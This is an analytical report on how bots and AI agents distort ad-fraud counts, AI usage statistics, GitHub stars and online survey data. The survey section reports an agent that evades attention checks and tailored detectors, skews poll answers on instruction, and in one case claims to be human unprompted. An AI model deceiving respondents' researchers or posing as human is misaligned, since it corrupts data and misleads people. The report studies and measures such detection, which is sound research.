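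Publishers have a better case when they complain that vendors count declared agents and other bots together in each site's invalid rate. Suppose a shoe-review site delivers 10,000 impressions, of which 1,000 go to declared shopping agents and 300 to other bots. Its invalid rate is 13 percent, and a cautious advertiser might leave. If the vendor listed the agents separately, the rate for the other 9,000 impressions would be 3.3 percent. The Media Rating Council has a similar concern, which it calls "publisher collateral damage", about sites that attract a lot of AI scraping.

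Each of these positions suits the company that holds it. HUMAN sells bot filtering and a product for managing agents on websites. DoubleVerify sells a service, announced in 2025, meant to exclude bad agents from an advertiser's counts and include good ones. The company charges by the number of ads it measures, so a new audience of agents would mean more business. If agents' impressions counted, advertisers would have to pay publishers for them.

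The council calls the question "agentic validity" and hasn't answered it. According to Rijo, the council expected in July 2026 to finish its AI standards by early 2027, but by November it was planning only a first draft for that date and gave no reason for the delay. Until the final rules appear, a vendor can defensibly file declared agents as GIVT.

Academic publishing has a similar problem. COUNTER, which sets the standard for measuring use of scholarly publishers' platforms, used to tell publishers to leave AI use out of their counts. NISO (2026) reported that COUNTER had instead drafted guidelines for tracking it because the use of agents had grown, including those that researchers use to mine large numbers of texts. If a chemist's agent opens 500 papers, the publisher hasn't gained 500 readers, but the chemist's library would want to know about that use before cancelling the subscription.

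### How much traffic comes from agents?

Most published figures for "AI traffic" mix browsing agents with crawlers. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, counted one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits in early 2025 and one for every 31 by the end of that year. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) also cites TollBit's count of more than 22 billion AI bot scrapes in the first half of 2026. These figures show how quickly AI companies' demand for web pages has grown, but they don't measure how much agents are buying. TollBit could even count an agent that looks like an ordinary browser as a human visitor.

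Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that Meta and OpenAI sent 89 percent of the agent requests HUMAN saw in October 2026. Muse alone sent 59 percent, and Comet sent 3.6 percent. About 85 percent of requests went to product and search pages, so the shoe buyer is a fairly typical case. However, HUMAN counts only the agents it recognises, on the sites it monitors. If many of those sites are shops, that would raise the share of product pages.

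These are shares of an unknown total. In February 2026, Azad and Waters put the scale at roughly hundreds of thousands of agent requests a day on websites and tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week. The second number is larger partly because one page can produce many bid requests, and it includes declared crawlers. Even 99 million bid requests a week would be about 14 million a day, less than half a percent of the lowest estimate for 3ve at its peak. HUMAN said at the time that agents weren't a main driver of abuse compared with established kinds of fraud.

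MediaPost reported that DoubleVerify had analysed nearly 2 billion interactions with declared and undeclared agents, but without a time period this count can't be compared with others. Even careful researchers can mix up such figures. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) first gives 38.7 percent as the share of leading websites that AI bots visited in 2024, and later as the share of all web traffic that came from AI bots.

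### Names and signatures

Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to recognise. An operator can publish the internet addresses its agent uses, register the agent with a company such as Cloudflare, or put the agent's name in the browser description, though any program can copy a name.

A newer system, Web Bot Auth, makes copying much harder. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent's operator creates two matching cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other.
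2. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of its request to a website.
3. The website checks the signature with the published key. A program without the secret key can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature.

Web Bot Auth is voluntary. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) observed in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, signs its requests. But Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas browser among the agents that don't take part, along with Comet and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. An operator that takes part can still choose which requests to sign.

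A valid signature shows who runs the software, but not whether a person asked for the visit or was watching, so it can't show whether anyone saw the ads on the page. A dishonest operator can also create its own keys and sign every request correctly, so the website still needs to decide which operators to trust.

### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

In 2026, three research teams tested whether websites could recognise agents from the traces they leave. Each team built its own website, sent agents and people to it, and trained a program to tell them apart. All three reported nearly perfect results, though in conditions much simpler than the open web.

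Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well a program identified visitors of a given type. The score falls when the program misses visitors of that type or wrongly assigns others to it, and a perfect score is 1.

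Browser characteristics alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, partly because several agents run in the same ordinary browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave more than 0.99. But when the researchers tested the program on a task it hadn't trained on, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behaviour alone, and was between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser characteristics added. The score also falls when the program mixes up two agents, which doesn't matter for counting ads. Ad counters most need to know how often the program classifies a person as a machine, and the F1 score doesn't measure that directly.

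Fayolle and colleagues used only technical traces, not behaviour, to identify visitors. They collected 1,383 visits from six agents, older automation tools and people. Their program identified the type of visitor correctly 99.3 percent of the time using all the traces, 60 percent using only the internet address, and 45 percent using only the way the software opens an encrypted connection. Agents on a user's own machine were the hardest to tell from people, since they share the person's connection and often the same browser. The researchers made the human visits themselves on two Linux computers, so the test included very little of the variety among real visitors.

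Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Their program identified every agent and every person correctly from behaviour, but was 77 to 86 percent accurate from timing or network data alone. The 30 people all used a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the network results may reflect that laptop more than people in general. The test site included deliberately confusing pages, and the researchers didn't check whether the program still worked on later versions of the agents.

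A perfect score on 30 people also doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. A program that wrongly flagged nearly 10 percent of all people would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on a random 30. Much smaller error rates matter when agents are rare. In the earlier detector example, 29 percent of the flagged impressions were human even though the detector wrongly flagged just 1 percent of people.

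Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. Wang and colleagues' scores levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone, or one minute with browser characteristics added. After three page or file requests, Kang and colleagues' combined score was only a little above 0.6. The ad auction is over by then, so a vendor could use behaviour to correct the count afterwards, but not to prevent the first ad from being shown to an agent.

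### What an agent loses by declaring itself

If websites block the agents that identify themselves, operators have a reason to stop identifying them. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site again. The tools fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think the tools probably caught it because it identified itself. Agents that identify themselves aren't always blocked, since ChatGPT Agent does so too and got through. Still, a customer using that site would generally have been better served by an agent that was less open about its identity than Manus.

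Blocking declared agents can also make the counts less accurate. Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits from agents, and 800 of them are declared. The site's vendor removes all the declared visits from the count and catches half of the other 200, so 100 agent visits are counted as human. The site then starts blocking declared agents, and the operators behind 600 of the declared visits stop identifying their agents. If the vendor still catches half of the undeclared visits, which now number 800, then 400 are counted as human. That is four times as many as before, although the number of agents hasn't changed.

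However, site owners don't always want to block bots. About 17 percent of sites on Cloudflare use some mechanism to block AI training, but fewer than 1 percent block search bots entirely, according to Rijo. Site owners accept search bots because the bots bring visitors. A shoe shop has a similar reason to let in an agent that places orders, but a news site funded by advertising gets little from an agent that reads an article for somebody else. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* (2026) reported that many publishers hadn't decided what to do about bots when the IAB Tech Lab released draft guidance on the options and their costs in May 2026.

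Legislators are trying to change the incentives. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI scraping bots to identify themselves and disclose their purpose. More than 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September to support it. New York had passed a narrower bill in June, covering AI crawlers on news sites. If bots disclosed their purpose, anyone counting visits could count a company's shopping agent separately from its training crawler. But both bills are mainly about scraping, and a shopping agent may not fall under either.

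A US Senate discussion draft would make it less risky for an AI agent to identify itself. Large platforms would have to report their reasons for denying an agent access, and those denials could be appealed, according to DLA Piper (2026). A small shop could presumably still turn away every agent that identified itself.

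## What do AI usage statistics count when agents are users?

A website owner who wants to count people can try to exclude agents. AI companies deliberately include agent activity in their usage figures, because agents are part of what they sell and a customer who leaves one running overnight is still a customer. Anyone who reads these figures as the number of people, or as how much those people do, will be misled, and the size of the error depends on the unit being counted.

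| Measure | One unit | Who counts it | How automation gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | An account that sent a message within seven days | The AI company | Programs open accounts, or keep idle ones active |
| Messages or conversations | One message, or one thread of messages | The AI company, or researchers with a public log | Scripts and agents send more than people can |
| Output tokens | A word, or piece of a word, that the model writes | The AI company | Agents work for hours on one instruction |
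| API calls | One request from a customer's software | The AI company | Every call comes from a program |
| Downloads | One request for a package or model file | The site that hosts the file | Servers fetch the same file repeatedly |
| Repository stars | One account's bookmark of a software project | GitHub | Sellers control many accounts |

### Weekly users

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November.

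OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. It excludes under-18s and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate. Its definition doesn't mention accounts run by programs. According to a press article, *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, OpenAI may count some people twice if they use several devices without logging in or have more than one account.

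A program could add to this total by opening its own account or by keeping a lapsed user in the count. Someone who set up a weekly news summary in March and never opened the app again might still count in November if OpenAI treats the scheduled instruction as a message.

Even a large error of this kind wouldn't overturn the main conclusion. If programs ran 5 percent of the accounts in November and none in July, the number of people would still have grown from about 1 billion to 1.14 billion. The error would matter more to anyone who needs an exact figure, such as a regulator whose rules take effect at a certain number of users.

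Paying users are harder to fake because each account costs money. More than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

### Twitter's 5 percent

For the first quarter of 2022, Twitter reported 229 million daily users and estimated that fewer than 5 percent of them, or at most about 11.5 million, were false or spam accounts. Each quarter, employees reviewed a random sample of about 9,000 accounts it had counted as daily users, using private data such as phone numbers and internet addresses.

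Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy Twitter and was trying to withdraw, disputed the method. His side ran accounts through Botometer, a public tool that scores how automated an account looks, and claimed that at least 10 percent of Twitter's daily users were false. Twitter replied that Botometer had rated Musk's account as probably a bot.

The harder question was whether reviewers could recognise a good fake. Sample size mattered less, because with 9,000 random accounts and a false share of 5 percent, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point. The two sides were also looking at different accounts. Twitter excluded known spam accounts before it drew its sample, while outsiders could examine only what was publicly visible. According to Twitter's lawyers, two firms that Musk hired estimated the false share at 5.3 and 11 percent. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before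 the trial, so no court decided who was right.

OpenAI publishes no comparable estimate for its weekly figure. If it did, readers would again need to know which accounts it had removed beforehand and how its reviewers told a person from a program.

### A thousand people and fifty agents

Agents can change the number of requests much more easily than the number of users. Suppose that 1,000 people each send an AI service 10 requests a day, for a total of 10,000. Then 50 of them each start an agent that sends 1,000 requests a day, while everyone keeps sending their own 10. The service now receives 60,000 requests a day from the same 1,000 people.

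| Conclusion | Is it right? |
|---|---|
| The service handles six times as many requests | Yes |
| Six times as many people use it | No, the number hasn't changed |
| The typical person sends 60 requests a day | No, 950 people still send 10 |
| People get six times as much work done | The log can't show this |
| The service needs more computing power | Yes |
| Customers spend six times as much | Only if they pay per request |

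Estimating the extra work requires knowing how many requests each task takes. If a person needs 10 requests per task, the original 1,000 people finish 1,000 tasks a day. If an agent needs 200, the agents finish another 250 tasks with their 50,000 requests. The amount of work then rises by 25 percent, while the number of requests rises by 500 percent.

The effect on spending depends on the contract. If each customer pays a flat $20 a month and each request costs the service 1 cent, monthly income stays at $20,000 while the service's computing bill rises from $3,000 to $18,000. An investor would be badly mistaken to read the extra requests as extra sales, but a chip supplier could rightly expect more orders.

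The agents can also change what people seem to use AI for. If a fifth of the human requests and all of the agents' requests are about programming, programming's share rises from 20 to 87 percent, even though 950 of the 1,000 people haven't changed their habits.

### Few people, many tokens

OpenAI's data contain a real version of this example. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, the company's agent for programming and other computer work. Among people with individual plans who had used either product in the four weeks to June 11, 2026, fewer than 1 percent had used Codex, but it produced 16.5 percent of the group's output tokens. The average Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as much text from Codex as the average person in the group got from ChatGPT.

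In organisations, 17.3 percent of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3 percent of the tokens. Codex's share of tokens also depends on how it is averaged. The average engineer at these organisations generated 26.8 percent of their tokens through Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3 percent of all the tokens that engineers generated. The second figure mostly reflects the heaviest users, so the first is the better measure of how far agents have spread.

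Time is no better as a unit, because one person can run several agents at once. The top 1 percent of OpenAI's employees had agents running for a total of about 71 hours a day. Johnston and colleagues excluded batch scripts from that measure, but they don't mention excluding them from their counts of users or tokens. They expect counts of active users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread.

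Agents don't explain all the growth in tokens, though. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, generated about seven times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Among organisations that were already customers in June, the increase was roughly fourfold, so new customers accounted for about half of the growth. Most of the output in that period came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not agents.

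The 63.3 percent for Codex is much higher, but it is from June, after a spring of rapid growth, and includes smaller business plans. If both studies are right, agents went from producing a small part of organisations' output to most of it within months. Comparing token totals across those months would therefore mean comparing different kinds of use.

### What counts as a conversation

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) regularly reports what people use ChatGPT for. It covers messages on individual plans and leaves out business accounts and Codex, which removes a lot of agent activity. For the first release, OpenAI says it sampled 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. The sample could still include messages sent by a script, if the script ran on an individual plan with a declared adult age.

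A small share of such accounts could distort the statistics. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the volume in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. If 250,000 of them, about one in 2,800, had each run a script that sent 1,000 messages a day, scripts would have sent about a tenth of all messages. Nobody has shown that this happened, and limits on messages per account would make it harder.

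Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers a broader range of uses: chat, the agents Claude Code and Cowork, and requests that customers' software sends directly to Anthropic through its API. The company acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The main report doesn't say whether Anthropic removes accounts operated by programs.

Anthropic reports the share of conversations that are "automated", meaning that the user hands over a task with little further input, for example by asking for a translation. This does not measure the share of bots, because a person typing at a keyboard can also have an automated conversation. In November 2025, 45 percent of conversations on Claude.ai were automated in this sense, according to Anthropic (2026). Software sends every API request, yet in September 2025 Anthropic classified only 77 percent of business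 uses of the API as automation.

Agents can also make AI use look smaller than it is. In the June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Anyone counting human messages would conclude that the Claude Code user used AI one-thirteenth as much, although both users ended up with an article.

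When work moves from one product to another, people can appear to have changed what they do. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of use on Claude.ai in February, down from 24 percent in November. Anthropic says this shows use becoming more diverse, but also reports that programming was moving from Claude.ai to the API. If programmers leave the website, the remaining use will look more varied even if nobody who stays does anything new.

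### API calls and downloads

An API call is one request from a customer's software to the model, so excluding automated calls would leave nothing to count. It would be more useful to know how many people are behind the calls, but the number of calls doesn't show this. A shop whose chatbot serves 10,000 customers and a programmer whose script sends 10,000 requests a night may each have one API account.

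Download counts have the same problem. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has explained that its counts include downloads by build servers, by other registries making copies, and by robots that analyse packages. If a team of five tests 40 changes a day on a server that reinstalls a package for each test, the server generates 1,200 downloads in 30 days. If an agent starts making changes too and the number of tests rises to 400 a day, the server generates 12,000 downloads, even though the same five people are using the package.

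Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, measures downloads by counting requests for particular files in each model's folder. A company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a student who keeps restarting a rented computer may download it every day. The count is a reasonable sign that some software uses a model, but a poor guide to how many people use it.

### Fake stars on GitHub

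GitHub is the main site where programmers share software. Its users can star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. Investors consider stars when judging start-ups, and programmers consider them when choosing software, so there is a market for fake stars. Sellers offer them in batches, often of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects within short periods. It found 6 million suspected fake stars, less than 2 percent of the 326 million stars in the data.

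The harm was much more concentrated than that percentage suggests. In July 2024, 16.7 percent of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month had run a suspected fake-star campaign. This was a problem for anyone looking for a newly popular project, though someone studying the growth of GitHub could probably ignore the fake stars. Many of the projects with suspected campaigns seemed to contain malicious software. Among those still online and not obviously spam, AI projects were the largest group.

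The researchers had no complete list of fake stars, so they tested their method on a malware campaign that others had exposed. The method caught 81 percent of the campaign's projects and 76 percent of its accounts. Also, 90 percent of the GitHub projects with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. This supports the method, though it doesn't prove that any particular star was fake. Some sellers use real people to add stars, which is more like a click farm than a bot.

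He and colleagues also checked whether anyone used the software. Of 738 published packages linked to projects with suspected fake-star campaigns, 70 percent had no other package in their registry that relied on them. Buying 500 stars is cheap, but persuading other programmers to build on your code is much harder. The fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

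### When one visit stands for several readers

So far, automation has mostly made the numbers too high, but it can make them too low on websites that people now read through an AI tool. For *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) built a test site with instructions for programmers and asked nine coding agents and six AI assistants to fetch them. Each tool got the same prompt three times, in February and March 2026.

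Nine of the 15 tools made a single request per prompt, four made two, one made three, and one made four. A person might have opened several pages, scrolled, and searched. The site's owner sees one request and no reading time, which in many analytics reports looks like a visitor who left immediately.

Some visits may not appear at all. Many sites count visitors with JavaScript that runs in the browser, and most of the coding agents didn't run it. Suppose 100 programmers used to open five pages each, for 500 page views, and now each sends an agent that makes one request. The server's log would show 100 requests, down 80 percent from 500, and a JavaScript counter might show none, even though the same 100 people still depend on the instructions.

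Borysenko goes further and argues that one visit by an AI crawler can replace visits by many people, since the AI tool can pass on what the crawler collected. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Every tool fetched the page again for each prompt, so each visit served one person's request. Measuring the effect would require records of how often AI tools answer from a stored copy, and only the companies that run the tools have those.

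### What researchers have caught so far

The clearest example of automation distorting records of AI use is in WildChat, a public research dataset of 4.8 million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing what they typed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's habits change as they use chatbots, found many prompts in it built from identical templates, for tasks such as translating text or picking out names. These prompts appeared to come from software using the free service as an API. To avoid most of them, the study used only conversations from before September 2024.

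WildChat's count of "users" is also doubtful, because it identifies them by internet address. As with the infected computers in 3ve, one person can have several addresses and several people can share one. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that WildChat's 2.64 million users were active over an average of 2.2 days, compared with 714 days for 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Part of this gap exists because donors needed at least 90 days of activity to take part. But a researcher who treated each address as a person would still conclude that nearly everyone who tries a chatbot soon stops using it.

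The evidence so far on the companies' own figures concerns how to interpret them. The Codex data show that token counts overstate how many people have taken up agents, and counts of human prompts can understate how much a person uses one. It is not yet clear whether programs noticeably inflate the number of weekly users. The timing of chats with Claude is some evidence that people are behind them. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and questions about sleep peak at around 5 a.m.

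## Are AI agents answering online surveys?

AI agents are answering some online surveys, but they appear to be rare on the better panels. People who ask a chatbot for help with a few questions are more common, and careless or dishonest people are probably still a bigger problem than either. Published figures for AI involvement range from nearly zero to 84 percent, mainly because researchers have counted different things in different places.

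Most of the evidence comes from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for pay. Prolific and CloudResearch Connect keep long-term records on their members and serve many academic researchers. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an older marketplace for small online jobs, including surveys. Probability panels instead recruit people at random, for example from a list of addresses, so a fraudster can't simply sign up.

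### Help, hand-over and infiltration

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three things that the debate often merges:

1. A person takes the survey and uses AI to help with some of the answers.
2. An agent completes a survey after a person gives it the link.
3. An agent holds an account inside a managed panel and takes one survey after another without a person, while the platform checks its identity, device and record.

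Infiltrating a panel is much harder than completing one survey. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, compared the first to robbing a bank vault and the second to robbing a piggy bank, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Methbot's operators also needed much more than a program that could load a page.

### What an agent can do with a questionnaire

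The current argument began in November 2025, when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* in the journal PNAS. Westwood (2025) tested an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person with a given age, education, income and political party. He repeated each main experiment 300 times, with a new invented person each time.

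Many surveys contain attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood gave the agent 20 of these checks 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials, or 99.8 percent. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7 percent of them.

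Westwood compared the cost of completing a typical survey, about 5 cents, with a payment of $1.50. That leaves about $1.45 per survey before the cost of getting and keeping accounts.

Westwood also calculated how many false responses would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put that lead outside the margin of error. The agent could have supplied these responses. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, the share of its answers backing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38 to 97 percent, while the party membership it reported barely changed.

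These numbers are small because the polls were close. If one candidate leads by 1 percentage point among 1,599 people, the lead is 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the other candidate would reverse it, and paid humans could supply those as well as AI agents could. The pollster would also have to select the attacker's false accounts. If it drew its sample at random from a panel of 100,000, the attacker would need more than 1,000 accounts to expect 17 of them in the poll.

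The 99.8 percent figure describes the agent's answers, not its behaviour on a web page. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers directly instead of having the agent fill in the form, though he showed separately that it could. He had no human sample to compare the agent with, and he concedes that its score on naming US state capitals, 75 percent, was unrealistically high for a typical person. He doesn't argue that agents already dominate survey panels.

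An ordinary commercial agent was less convincing. For *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (2025), Martherus, Podkul and colleagues gave OpenAI's Operator the link to their own survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It passed every attention check and claimed to be human whenever it was asked, although nobody had told it to. But all its visits came from data centres, and it pasted its written answers instead of typing them. A routine check like those ad counters use for general invalid traffic might have caught it.

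There is also some evidence of agents in managed panels. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, says CloudResearch has detected fully autonomous agents trying to complete surveys on its platforms. They made up less than 0.1% of traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a handful were expensive and impressive. Like any vendor's count, this one leaves out the agents that CloudResearch failed to recognise.

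### Seven platforms, and a human baseline

Counting AI agents in real surveys requires a test that agents fail and people pass. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 possible tests into one survey and gave it to AI agents and to 211 people who took it in person. They kept the five tests that worked best, including one that examines how a respondent types. Five of the 211 people (2.4 percent) failed at least one of these tests.

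The researchers then recruited respondents from seven online platforms. The share who failed a test ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on MTurk.

Some people also fail the tests, so these percentages need the earlier correction for a detector's mistakes. The five tests detected every agent that worked alone, except one whose designer knew the tests in advance, so sensitivity is close to 100 percent for agents like these. For Prolific, the corrected share is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7 percent.

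| Platform | Respondents | Failed a test | AI share if 2.4% of people fail | AI share if 6% of people fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
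| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 37.2% |

The last column shows each platform's share if everyone who failed on Prolific were human and humans on the other platforms failed equally often. Prolific's share would fall to zero and Verasight's by more than half, but MTurk's would hardly change. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the individual numbers. The samples are also small. Verasight's 8.6 percent is nine people, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance.

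### Do careless people fail these tests?

The 2.4 percent comes from people who took the survey with research assistants present. Someone at home with a television on may behave differently, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people online may look up answers or copy and paste text. The researchers also chose the five tests partly because these 211 people rarely failed them, so the false positive rate is a little lower than it would be in a new group.

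Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the failures. One kind of test uses instructions that people can't see, so a bored person can't follow them by accident. But someone who pastes a question into a chatbot may copy the hidden instruction too, and someone who pastes the reply back will have typed very little. These people would fail as if they were agents. The typing test alone flagged 37 percent of respondents on MTurk and nobody in the in-person group. Some of that 37 percent could easily be people using AI.

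Researchers have mistaken people on MTurk for machines before. In 2022, two psychologists judged that less than 3 percent of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. Between 2018 and 2023, Litman's team studied respondents with a history of bad data, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The team showed them pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96 percent gave the Indian name. Video interviews then confirmed that people were behind the accounts. Many spoke little English and wanted the money. Someone in that position now has a good reason to use a chatbot. Litman's company sells access to better-vetted respondents, so it benefits when researchers distrust MTurk, but the video interviews are strong evidence that these respondents were human.

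Agents are also harder to catch when a person helps them. The five tests flagged only two-thirds of the surveys that OpenAI's Atlas browser completed with a person's help, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. If all the AI use on a platform involved such help, the corrected shares would be about one and a half times those in the table. False positives raise the estimate and missed cases lower it, and nobody has measured how often either occurs among ordinary respondents at home.

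The agent whose designer knew the tests was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Anyone running it for the payment would lose money, but a government or campaign that wanted to change a poll might accept a loss of about $5 per response.

### Prolific's own count

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer agents. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and looked mainly for signs that software was operating the browser. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and 1 percent or less everywhere else.

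Prolific funded the study and built the detector, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported. Two of the authors, including lead author Andrew Gordon, work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and none of the 124 that people completed.

Even with no errors on 124 people, the false positive rate could still be about 2 percent. The 1 percent or less flagged as agents outside MTurk could therefore all be human. The trial is weaker evidence about missed agents, because the 125 agent surveys came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own. A well-disguised agent of another kind might pass.

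The responses that the detector flagged also scored low on consistency and comprehension, whereas chatbots given the same survey by the researchers beat humans on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon and colleagues infer that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. That seems right, but we learn little from it about agents that escaped detection, since their answers would look like those of an unusually careful person.

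The two studies' headline figures differ, but both studies ranked MTurk last by a wide margin and found few problems on Prolific. Two differences in method could account for much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' typing test would flag a person who pastes from a chatbot, but Gordon and colleagues' detector should not, because that person uses an ordinary browser. Gordon's team also recruited people with high approval ratings, meaning that researchers had usually accepted their earlier work.

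### What ChatGPT histories reveal

A third study looked at what people had asked ChatGPT instead of relying on detectors of this kind. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for messages that participants sent to ChatGPT while taking a study, and had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT's replies had contributed to an answer.

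ChatGPT helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent. That estimate doesn't depend much on the AI model's judgment, because people sent ChatGPT messages of any kind during only 1.76 percent of submissions. The share didn't rise detectably in more than three years.

Twenty-one of the 408 people, about 5 percent, accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without them, the share of submissions that were assisted falls from 1.00 to 0.40 percent. By contrast, 68 percent of the group had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

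The help often affected only part of a survey. In 40 percent of the assisted submissions, the person had a single exchange with ChatGPT. But in 55 percent, ChatGPT supplied content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, which is the kind of answer a researcher most needs from the person.

Researchers rarely penalised AI assistance. They approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7 percent of the others. Among submissions with a recorded payment decision, 60 involved the use of ChatGPT where the instructions visibly forbade it, and researchers paid for all 60. Some researchers may have paid workers but excluded their answers from the analysis, so these figures don't show how many assisted answers reached published results.

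The 1 percent estimate could be too low because 76.5 percent of the group used another AI service more than once a month, and the study didn't include those histories. If the other services together were used for as many submissions as ChatGPT was, the total would be at most 2 percent. The estimate could also be too low if the people who donated their histories were more honest than average. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because only about 63 percent of its workers use ChatGPT weekly.

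This method can't find agents inside a panel. A person running 50 false accounts is unlikely to give researchers their chat history. The study is the best evidence so far on how often ordinary Prolific members get help from ChatGPT, but it provides almost no information about professional fraud.

### Why the estimates differ

The rate of suspected AI use can vary widely between survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with the same entry requirements. Their tests flagged 8 percent of the 50 Prolific participants for using AI, compared with 83.7 percent of the 49 MTurk participants. About 41 percent of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

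Estimates also vary with the task. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, but people have more reason to use one when they have to write a paragraph than when they only have to tick boxes. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, considers tasks with a lot of text the most vulnerable. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over every kind of study, so an overall rate of 1 percent could include some studies with 30 percent and many with none.

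The figures also use different units:

| Result | Share of what? | What counts? |
|---|---|---|
| 83.7%, Xu and Malkin | MTurk participants in one survey | Tests flag AI use |
| 68.4%, Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific workers who use ChatGPT weekly | ChatGPT helped at least once, ever |
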